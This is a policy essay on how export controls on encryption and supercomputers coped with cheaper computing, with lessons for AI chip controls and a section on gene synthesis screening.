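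The machine found the key in 56 hours partly by luck, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. Its average search time was 4.5 days, according to *The Current State of DES* (1998) in Dr. Dobb's Journal, a programming magazine. That is between the estimates Blaze and colleagues had made for a $300,000 budget: three hours with custom chips and 19 days with standard ones. In January 1999, a worldwide team including volunteers broke another DES key in just under 23 hours, EFF (1999) reported.

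Experts had foreseen the decline but disagreed about how soon it would matter. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) said DES would probably be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only very determined and well-funded organisations could attack it. Two years later, a non-profit organisation broke it at a cost of about $250,000. The report was mainly concerned with insiders and small-time thieves, few of whom could have spent that much, but it also noted that searching for a key becomes roughly a thousand times easier every fifteen years.

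### From 56 bits to no general limit

The same committee proposed that the government let companies export 56-bit DES easily, then raise the permitted strength periodically as technology improved. Critics of the export rules had expected the committee to side with the administration, because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and many had worked in government.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that lets the authorities obtain a user's key. Diffie and Landau remark that officials avoided the older term, "key escrow", because Clipper had given it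 a bad name.

The bargain ended before the two years were up. In September 1998 the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit exports, and a rule that December removed the requirement for key-recovery plans. In *New Crypto Regs*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, Alan Davidson (1998) said the changes granted "only limited relief". By then, customers around the world expected 128-bit keys.

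Later that year American diplomats won an agreement that looked lasting. The 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to free mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls. This implied that members would control anything stronger, including members that had never restricted encryption. Then a report to the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, an American and British network for intercepting satellite and other commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that it was meant for commercial espionage and that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves.

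In 1999, a bill in Congress to loosen the controls passed all five committees with jurisdiction. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September that the administration would make similar changes by regulation. Diffie and Landau point out that this let the administration keep control of the details, which it would have lost under a new law. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. That June the European Union ended encryption export controls among its members and close trading partners, and in July the United States announced that it would match the change.

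### How much did cheap computing explain?

The falling cost of brute force explains only part of why the limits failed. Keeping pace with Moore's law by adding one bit every 18 months would have raised the 1992 limit of 40 bits to 44 by 1998. The government actually raised it to 56, the equivalent of 24 years of Moore's law in six years, and companies still called the new limit inadequate. Part of the increase made up for a starting point that was already too low, but even allowing for that, the limit rose much faster than computing costs fell.

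Strong encryption had always needed little computing power, so cheaper computing also did not help the people the controls were meant to keep it from. Faster computers made the weak, permitted products easier to break, which if anything helped the NSA. But this weakened political support for the controls, since companies and civil liberties groups could use every broken key as a simple demonstration that the law forced customers to buy weak encryption.

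Customers might have rejected the weaker export products even if computers had stopped improving. The National Research Council observed that buyers who compared two versions of a product treated the stronger one as the normal level of security and the weaker one as inferior. An export version with 40-bit or 56-bit keys therefore looked inferior beside a domestic version with 128-bit keys.

Buyers could turn to other suppliers. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. That count overstates the competition. The National Research Council's committee read brochures for some of the foreign products and found elementary mistakes, including a British product that accepted a one-character key, though it did not think American products were any better on average. A more important gap was in general-purpose software with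 built-in encryption, such as word processors or web browsers, where a government study found no foreign products.

James Lewis, who handled the 2000 rules at the Commerce Department, later wrote in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the government lifted the restrictions. The evidence from 1996 does not show displacement on that scale, although rivals had four more years to catch up before the rules changed. American companies had reason to act before they were displaced, because so much of their revenue came from abroad.

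Diffie and Landau put the most emphasis on the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption and made it easy to send software across borders. Online shoppers needed to send card numbers safely, and sellers could no longer treat encryption as a specialist product for banks and armies. The committee also pointed out that a single program taken abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of perfect copies.

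Open-source software, whose authors publish the code for others to use and change, was another problem for the export limits. Export law assumed that a product had a manufacturer whom officials could identify and hold responsible, which was not true of software written by a scattered group of volunteers. Even if an open-source operating system was exported from the United States without encryption, programmers elsewhere could add it far more easily than they could to a commercial system whose code was secret.

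The law was uncertain because source code resembles both a machine part and a piece of writing. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a new encryption program online. Instead of applying for a licence, he sued, arguing that requiring one violated his right to free speech. A district court and then a federal appeals court agreed. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. The case added to the pressure on the export limits but did not settle whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

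The government's own purchasing also gave it a reason to loosen the export rules. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not add strong encryption to their products if doing so meant they could not sell them abroad. Officials could either pay for special versions or loosen the rules.

Falling computing costs better explain when the government retreated than why. They made the 40-bit limit, and then the 56-bit limit, a public embarrassment within a few years. The government could have kept raising the limit in response, but no limit would have stopped people from copying a program that cost almost nothing to run.

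### Did the controls work for forty years?

Diffie and Landau welcomed the end of the controls but still conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their conclusion carries some weight because they were critics with a commercial interest in looser rules. The National Research Council also found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the spread of encryption. Its committee considered delay one of the controls' two main purposes. Senior intelligence officials acknowledged that their ability to intercept communications would shrink in the long run, whatever the rules. Judged as a way to delay that loss, the controls could have been useful even though they eventually collapsed.

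The controls also slowed the spread of strong encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. A company that sold a stronger version at home had to support two versions, and its foreign customers could see that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore shipped the weak version everywhere. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption but limited the version it offered for download to 40 bits, and most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace, though many probably did not.

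Some of this caution went beyond what the law required. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of computer users, included a small amount of code for encrypting messages. To avoid the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code, including the parts that confirmed identities. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad.

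It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. For most of the forty years, there was hardly any civilian market for them to restrict. As late as 1996, encryption was not widely used even by Americans, who could legally buy it at any strength. The National Research Council attributed this partly to the export rules and partly to a lack of interest in security. The controls also did little against the most important targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers. They probably worked best against organisations that would use encryption if it came with their software but would not go looking for it.

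That is still a substantial effect, because an agency that collects messages in bulk benefits when most people keep the default settings, even if anyone determined can get strong encryption. The export limits stopped working once ordinary users and the companies that sold to them wanted strong encryption as standard.

### What replaced key length

The new rules regulated exports according to the type of product and who would receive it. This approach had precedents. Even under the munitions rules, products designed only for banking could use keys of any length. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration (1998), the Commerce Department's export office, allowed companies to sell general-purpose encryption of any strength to banks in listed countries. That December, the bureau added insurers, medical users and online merchants.

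The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) relaxed the limits further by letting companies export products of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers after a single technical review. A company could ship if the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of receiving a complete request. Sales to foreign governments still required a licence unless the product counted as retail.

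A retail product was one that companies sold widely and in large volumes, without tailoring it to each customer or supporting it extensively after the sale. Products for protecting communications infrastructure, such as the central equipment of a national telephone network, did not qualify. Companies could export retail products to governments as well as private buyers. The rules released the products that most people wanted but kept controls on those that protected national communications systems. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because those systems are the main target of American interception.

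Internet and telephone companies fell between the two groups. They could use any encryption product to serve the general public but needed a licence to provide a service specifically for a government, such as a private network for one of its agencies. The boundary was not always clear, especially in countries where the state owned part of the telephone company.

The bureau regulated published source code most lightly. Anyone who posted it online only had to send the bureau a copy or the web address, usually by email, with no review afterward. The bureau also did not count posting code for anyone to download as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination. Embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, otherwise stayed in place.

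Key length still played a minor role. Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, and some others with keys of up to 56 bits, moved to a category that needed no licence after review. If the bureau had already classified a product, the company could lengthen its key by sending a letter in which a company official certified that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Eight years earlier, the same change could have caused a readily exportable product to be classified as a munition.

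The bureau soon loosened the rules further. A second *Revisions to Encryption Items*, issued in October 2000, removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries. The bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, later abolished the licence exception for key recovery, calling the exception obsolete.

Encryption is still on the American control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) kept the general exception for encryption and the separate treatment of mass-market products, and both are still in force. A product with a shared-key cipher still comes under the encryption controls only if its key is longer than 56 bits. Almost every modern product exceeds that length, so the requirements depend on the product and the customer. Companies now classify many ordinary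 products themselves and report to the government once a year. In 2021 the bureau stopped requiring an email notice for published source code, except where the code uses non-standard encryption.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weakened export versions caused harm fifteen years after the rules that produced them ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. In the 1990s, engineers built export-grade options into this process so that American software could connect to restricted foreign versions. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that TLS, the standard that protects web connections, still included these options in 1999. Many servers kept supporting them long after anyone needed to.

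Researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA found a flaw, made public in March 2015 as FREAK, that made some of this leftover support for export-grade encryption dangerous. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using an export-grade 512-bit public key, even though both supported much stronger ones. In *FREAK*, Schneier (2015) compares this to cutting a shop's telephone line so that it can't verify a stolen credit card and accepts a signature instead.

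In the 1970s, estimates based on the best methods of the day put the time needed to break a 512-bit key at more than 50 billion years, according to *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization*, from the Dutch research institute CWI. In 1999, CWI helped break the first 512-bit challenge number with about 300 computers. By 2015, anyone could break a 512-bit key in about seven hours on rented machines for about $100, and about 12 percent of popular websites, including the NSA's public site, seemed to be vulnerable, according to *FREAK Attack* (2015), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

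Cheap computing was only part of the reason the export limits failed. Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that experts had thought the old export-grade options were harmless because they wrongly believed that hardly any servers still offered them and that browsers would choose something better.

A second flaw, Logjam, followed within months and affected another common method of agreeing on a key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations, so an attacker could do most of the work once and reuse it. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The shared number left connections to 7 percent of the million most popular websites vulnerable.

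The people at risk included Americans with up-to-date browsers, whom nobody had meant to restrict. Websites and browser makers could remove the old options once they knew about them, but the 1990s rules had put those options in software worldwide.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Encryption export limits and compute-based AI controls both depend on numerical thresholds that governments change slowly. The National Research Council complained in 1996 that the encryption rules had not changed significantly in four years, long enough for several generations of products. Under both sets of rules, exporters also lose sales abroad and warn that foreign rivals will take those sales.

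The comparison with encryption is closest for AI software, since anyone can copy an open-weight model as freely as PGP. A rule requiring a licence to publish model weights might also face a free-speech challenge like Bernstein's, which raised a question the courts left open.

Chips differ from software because copying a chip requires a factory. One smuggled copy of PGP could serve every user in a country, whereas a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. The encryption controls offer a direct test of this difference, because companies sold encryption as both software and hardware. The controls failed to contain software, but the National Research Council found that they had been reasonably effective in containing exports of American hardware, and that officials could handle such devices much like traditional munitions.

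Cheaper computing also made a permitted 40-bit product less useful to its buyer every year, whereas better training methods make a permitted AI chip more useful. Foreign customers had good reason to reject export-grade encryption, but they may be satisfied with a chip just below the legal limit. A slower chip also doesn't leave behind a weakness for everyone else, as export-grade encryption did with FREAK.

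Lewis nevertheless expects chip controls to strengthen foreign competitors, as the encryption controls did. Encryption is weak evidence for this, because a competent team could write an encryption product from published research, while advanced chips depend on equipment that very few companies make. Lewis's examples of satellites and drones are stronger evidence, because they are physical goods like chips, and other countries learned to build their own when the United States refused to sell them.

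## What happened to export limits on supercomputers as computers got faster?

Export limits on supercomputers are the closest precedent for a legal threshold on computing power. The United States raised its limit almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, then changed the unit of measurement and kept raising the limit. Officials usually set each new limit just above the performance of the computers that manufacturers were about to sell.

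### MTOPS and the country tiers

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Companies calculated each model's rating with a formula that depended mainly on the clock rate of its processors (the number of cycles they run each second). They needed an export licence if the rating exceeded the limit for the buyer's country.

Fast computers help armies design weapons, break codes and manage battles. For nuclear weapons, how much they help depends on what a country already knows. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, notes that scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating an explosion requires secret data from real tests. A country with such data can use a supercomputer to replace some further tests and hide its progress.

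In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2, which included most of Latin America, needed them for machines above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

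Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, which was hard in China because many state companies there had military ties. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers illegally, according to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*, a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received an $8.5 million fine.

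In November 1997 Congress required companies to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, which gave officials ten days to object. The president also had to justify each increase in the limit by reporting on foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect on national security.

### From 195 MTOPS to 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS

The table gives the limits that applied to countries such as China. In 2006 the unit changed to Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), which counts different operations from the earlier unit, so limits from before and after the change cannot be converted exactly.

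| Date | Limit above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS (military), 12,300 (civilian) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS (all buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
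| June 2011 | 1.5 WT |
| July 2012 | 3.0 WT |
| August 2014 | 8.0 WT |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT |
| By 2022 | 29 WT |
| March 2023 | 70 WT |

If a limit rises from L₁ to L₂ over *t* years, its average yearly growth factor is

r = (L₂ / L₁)^(1/t)

For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, or 1.73× a year. For military buyers, it rose from 2,000 to the same level over the same period, or 2.1× a year. Over the decade from 1992, the limit doubled about once a year. The later limits, measured in WT, rose more slowly, by about 1.3× a year from 2006 to 2023. The limit stayed at 0.75 WT for five years, then grew more than tenfold in just over three.

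Ordinary computers soon passed the early limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996, a Chinese military buyer would have needed a licence for any of them, and a Chinese civilian buyer for all but the slowest. Lewis, the former Commerce Department official who handled the encryption rules, recalls a 1999 television commercial that showed a "dangerous" Mac surrounded by tanks.

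By 2004, though, the limit had risen well above desktop performance. In August 2000 it was seven to nine times the rating of the fastest mass-market processor, and in 2004 it was 16 to 32 times the rating of a typical new desktop. Officials had given up control over a growing range of machines that were much faster than ordinary desktops.

### Clusters and the wrong measure

GAO concluded in December 2000 that the export control system did not work, because buyers could link uncontrolled computers together and MTOPS no longer measured performance reliably (*System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*).

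A cluster is a group of linked computers that each work on part of a problem and combine their results over a network. When the export limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, researchers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of 2000 have a combined rating of 70,000 MTOPS, but a real cluster would need more to reach that speed because the machines lose time sharing out work and exchanging results.

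Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, according to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Some of the necessary software was free online, and universities around the world taught the programming. Clemson University in South Carolina and the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country, both had clusters. Livermore's analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

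Clusters could only partly replace supercomputers. The best performed up to about a third as well as the leading parallel supercomputers of the day. They were also harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. GAO noted that this mattered less where skilled labour was cheap, as in India and China. A limit on single machines could still work for problems that can't be divided into parts and for battlefield uses that need answers faster than a cluster can give them.

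MTOPS was also an unreliable measure of performance. The formula left out the time a processor spends fetching data from memory and the speed of the connections inside the machine, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently. Experts who met in December 1997 found that ratings could already be wrong by a factor of two, and they expected the error to grow because new processor designs depended increasingly on moving data quickly.

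A technical committee that advised the Commerce Department examined three replacements:

- **Counting processors** was simple, and officials would not have had to change the number each time chips improved. But the industry did not agree on what counted as one processor, and the same count would have allowed ever faster machines.
- **Measuring power use** compared a computer's electricity consumption and rated speed with the size of its case. The committee rejected this because two equally fast machines could score differently if one had a bigger case.
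- **Running a standard test**, such as the Linpack benchmark, would have measured real performance. The result depended on the buyer's operating system, however, and designers could have built machines to get around any test that the law named.

None of the three solved the clustering problem, because each still rated one machine at a time. GAO also listed ideas from other experts. One was to require licences only for machines fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, so the limit would rise automatically. Another was to tie the limit to the speed of chips already in mass production. A government official objected that using chip speed would not reflect national security interests, but the same objection applied to the limits officials were choosing.

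### Was there a good case for raising the limits?

Falling costs did not force every increase in the limits. GAO found in its 1998 report that officials had relied heavily on a Stanford University study for the 1996 decision. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable worldwide and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis behind that conclusion. The study was also meant to assess how countries such as China could use the machines, but it did not, because the government had not collected the necessary intelligence.

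GAO checked foreign suppliers itself and found evidence to the contrary. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to follow American rules. Only three Japanese companies competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3. Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's machines reached an estimated 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, while Russia had apparently never built anything faster than 2,000. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3, according to GAO's testimony to Congress that September.

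The Commerce Department replied that judging export limits by foreign supply was a Cold War test that made little sense in a global market, and that computers were not a chokepoint for weapons production. GAO asked for the research behind the second claim and received none beyond the Stanford study. The number of licences approved fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licences in less than two years. In June 1998, more than two years after the relaxed limits took effect, the Energy Department concluded that such machines could help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, especially under a ban on nuclear testing.

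Officials openly tied later increases to the market. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The president's report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that an official study had found at or below the new limit.

The 2002 increase had an even weaker basis. Industry representatives said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS, would soon be widely available. The president's report named ten companies as suppliers. GAO contacted them for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Defense Department officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers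 at or below the new limit met 98 percent of the department's military computing needs.

GAO called the controls ineffective in 2000 but objected to loosening them in 2002, arguing that unrestricted sales would spare foreign governments the trouble of relying on clusters. The two positions are compatible because a clustered computer that is slow and awkward to run is still a worse tool than a finished one from a manufacturer. The departments disagreed about how much trouble clusters were. The State Department considered control hopeless because of clusters, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that clusters did not match single machines.

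### A formula aimed at the top end

In 2006 the government tried to limit the controls to machines that clusters could not easily replace. Its reviewers were most concerned about vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once and suit some demanding weapons calculations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), MTOPS arguably rated these machines too low. It also overstated the scientific performance of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because it counted the arithmetic on short numbers that those processors used for sound and video.

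The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. If Rᵢ is the speed of processor *i*, in trillions of such operations per second, then

APP = Σ wᵢRᵢ

with a weight *w* of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS. A vector computer therefore reached the 0.75 WT limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. Much AI training now uses shorter numbers, which this formula ignores, so the current AI chip rules use a different measure.

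The change helped the control distinguish specialised machines from ordinary ones, but it did not stop clustering. The bureau acknowledged that it chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

The limit soon began rising again to keep up with ordinary products. In 2011, the stated aim was to keep controls on leading-edge computers and lift them from older ones (Federal Register, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, 2011). The limit rose again in 2012. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014), the bureau attributed the 2014 increase to processors with more cores, the units that do the calculating. Another rule raised the limit in 2016.

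By 2022, ordinary business servers were approaching the export limit of 29 weighted teraflops (WT), and banks and hospitals wanted more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) therefore raised the limit to 70 WT. The countries that had agreed on the new limit expected it to leave enough room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications.

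### Did the rising limit still control anything?

Officials can raise an export limit regularly and still keep control. If the limit stays below the fastest machines, a rival has to make do with slower equipment. This works only if the rival has no easy substitute and officials are willing to refuse some sales. If officials raise the limit only because everyone can already buy machines below the new limit, they are acknowledging that they have lost control.

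American officials rarely refused supercomputer sales above the export limit. In 2001 they approved 15 of 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, including six for China. Substitutes of 70,000 MTOPS existed when the limit was 28,000. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls and kept them only because the 1997 law required them. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

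Licences usually set conditions on a computer's location and use, but inspectors could confirm only its location, so licences were less useful than they could have been for monitoring what buyers did with the machines. China decided when inspections took place, and by January 2002 the Commerce Department still had more than 700 inspections to complete.

The government also gave up some control before it had to. In 1996, American and Japanese companies still made almost all the fastest machines, and the two governments had coordinated their exports since 1984. Keeping the lower limits would probably have made it harder for China to get powerful computers for a few more years, at least for problems that clusters handled badly, but it would not have kept China from large amounts of computing power for much longer. The 2006 formula was the most serious attempt to keep control over the fastest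 machines, but the available record does not show that it stopped anyone from getting an important one.

Lewis argues in *H200* that the controls also encouraged China to build its own chip industry. This effect is hard to isolate because China had other reasons to want one. China also had less reason to replace American machines than it would have had under a strict ban, because the limits rose so quickly and so few exports were refused.

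Today's rules address clustering more directly than MTOPS did. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that they cover individual chips and also restrict the use of chips in supercomputers above certain thresholds. Faster ordinary products still put pressure on the limits, because CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that a general-purpose processor also needs a licence if it is fast enough to cross the chip threshold. A threshold on training compute is harder to avoid by clustering, because linking machines does not reduce the number of operations in a training run. Spreading the run over many sites could make it harder to detect, though.

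Raising the limit is riskier for AI than it was for supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Designing a similar aircraft a few years later would have required nearly as much computing, so a higher limit released only the abilities that the extra speed provided. When a government raises an AI limit to keep up with faster chips, it allows more computing power, and better training methods also get more capability from each unit of that power.

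## How has gene synthesis screening coped with cheaper DNA?

Companies that make DNA to order check what each customer has requested and who the customer is, whatever the size or price of the order. Unlike the export limits on encryption and supercomputers, this screening doesn't depend mainly on a fixed number, so cheaper DNA doesn't by itself let a dangerous order through. Providers still use much the same method as they did when DNA cost hundreds of times more. But lower prices have made the checks expensive relative to the product, and new machines and methods are making customers less dependent on the companies that do the checking.

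### From an order to a shipment

Laboratories usually buy DNA online. DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four chemical units called bases, which are written as letters. The customer submits a sequence, and the provider builds the molecule and ships it. Many providers also sell RNA, a related molecule that carries the genes of some viruses. Most laws use the term "nucleic acids", which covers both DNA and RNA.

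When an order arrives, software compares it with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If part of the order resembles an entry, an employee examines the match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The provider also checks the customer's employer and publications, and searches sanctions lists, to judge whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. It then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

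Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), share a screening protocol. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, they compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens. They supply genes from those pathogens only to government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies that demonstrably do legitimate research. A match alone does not block a sale, because vaccine researchers need genes from dangerous viruses.

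A DNA order describes the product itself, whereas training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio helped to write, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where a government might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None seemed as promising, partly because a DNA sequence reveals far more about a buyer's purpose than ordinary laboratory equipment does. An order for AI chips, like one for pipettes, reveals little about how the buyer will use them.

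Screening does use one number that can go out of date, the minimum length of the sequences that providers check. Providers generally skip anything shorter because a very short piece may occur in many organisms and gives little indication of its source. The consortium's protocol set the minimum at 200 bases, and American officials later planned to reduce it to 50. As scientists get better at joining short pieces, regulators have to lower the minimum to keep the same protection, much as they would have to lower a compute threshold as training methods improve.

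### The price of DNA and the cost of a check

In 2002, making the genome (the complete genetic sequence) of poliovirus cost $300,000. By June 2026 the same genetic material cost less than $1,000 at commercial rates, according to IFP. A fall of 300× over 24 years works out at

300^(1/24) ≈ 1.27× a year

or a halving about every three years. This is slower than the 1.5× a year estimated for computing hardware, and far slower than most estimates of algorithmic progress. The calculation is rough, because the 2002 figure is the cost of a pioneering experiment and the later one covers only materials.

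Screening costs don't automatically fall with the price of DNA. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that checks will take up a growing share of companies' costs, which makes it harder for companies that screen to compete with those that don't. Checking customers costs more than comparing sequences, because people have traditionally done it by hand, while free software can check thousands of bases per second.

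A study that IFP cites found that checking one customer costs $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical order for a gene-length piece of DNA costs $70 to $210. The table gives the cost of one check as a percentage of the order, and includes a hypothetical $35 order to show the effect of a further halving in price.

| Price of the order | Human check ($14.04) | AI-assisted check ($1.18) |
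|---|---|---|
| $210 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| $70 | 20% | 1.7% |
| $35 (hypothetical) | 40% | 3.4% |

These percentages apply to a new customer's first order. The average is lower for a provider whose customers return often, and it would be lower still if researchers could prove their legitimacy once and use the result with every provider. At 1.27× a year, DNA prices would take about ten years to fall by as much as AI assistance has already cut the cost of a check, so falling DNA prices probably won't cancel out the savings from automation soon.

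Even a cheap check gives a provider little in return. If screening prevents a pandemic, everyone benefits, but the provider alone pays for the check and may lose impatient customers. If someone later misuses DNA that a provider sold, investigators may not be able to trace it to the provider without good records. IFP also notes that nobody is known to have built a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, so companies tend to consider the risk small. For these reasons, responsible providers have repeatedly asked governments to make screening compulsory for their competitors.

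### Twenty years of voluntary rules

The poliovirus experiment showed that scientists could build a virus without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Private groups moved first, developing screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the moment when a digital sequence becomes a physical product, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

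Several of the largest providers formed the IGSC in 2009. The next year the US Department of Health and Human Services published the first screening guidance by any national government. The department asked providers to check both sequences and customers and to investigate further if either check raised a concern. The guidance was voluntary and less detailed than the IGSC's own protocol, also from 2010.

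*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, explains that the guidance became outdated because it focused on the whole genomes of listed pathogens while researchers were learning to rebuild such genomes from fragments. The lists also had gaps. In a 2017 study, scientists used legally purchased DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. The orders raised no alarm because providers flagged only sequences that overlapped with listed agents, according to Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The consortium updated its protocol that year. In 2023 the government revised its guidance to also cover short strands, a wider range of sequences and the makers of benchtop synthesizers.

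The Biden administration then tied screening to research money. Under a framework from April 2024, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy DNA and synthesizers from companies that followed the rules. The Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies* lists the main duties as checking every order, verifying customers who ordered sequences of concern, reporting suspicious orders and keeping records for three years. Companies only had to declare that they complied. The minimum sequence length for screening would fall from 200 bases to 50 in October 2026.

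The funding requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 version while other organisations paused, the Arms Control Association reports. For about fifteen months after the deadline, providers did not know which standard they would have to meet. Political delay caused this gap, not cheaper DNA, though the technology kept improving.

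### Test orders and redesigned proteins

Tests of the voluntary system found serious weaknesses. In late 2023, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers under FBI supervision, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026). DC Journal reports that 36 of the providers shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the experiment, wrote in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the fragments were surprisingly easy to obtain, even from companies that check orders.

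The students imitated a customer who was trying to avoid detection, so the result means that consortium membership gave little protection against such a customer, not that 36 companies had no screening. IFP says that experts "hotly debated" the method but that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. IFP's writers worked on one of those studies and reviewed two others. The researchers kept the results private to avoid exposing weaknesses, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check them.

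A fragment of viral DNA is also far from a working virus, and the Arms Control Association points out that making a biological weapon still takes many difficult steps and extensive expertise. The tests measured how well one barrier works, not how likely an attack is, but they are strong evidence against relying on companies' own declarations, as the 2024 framework did.

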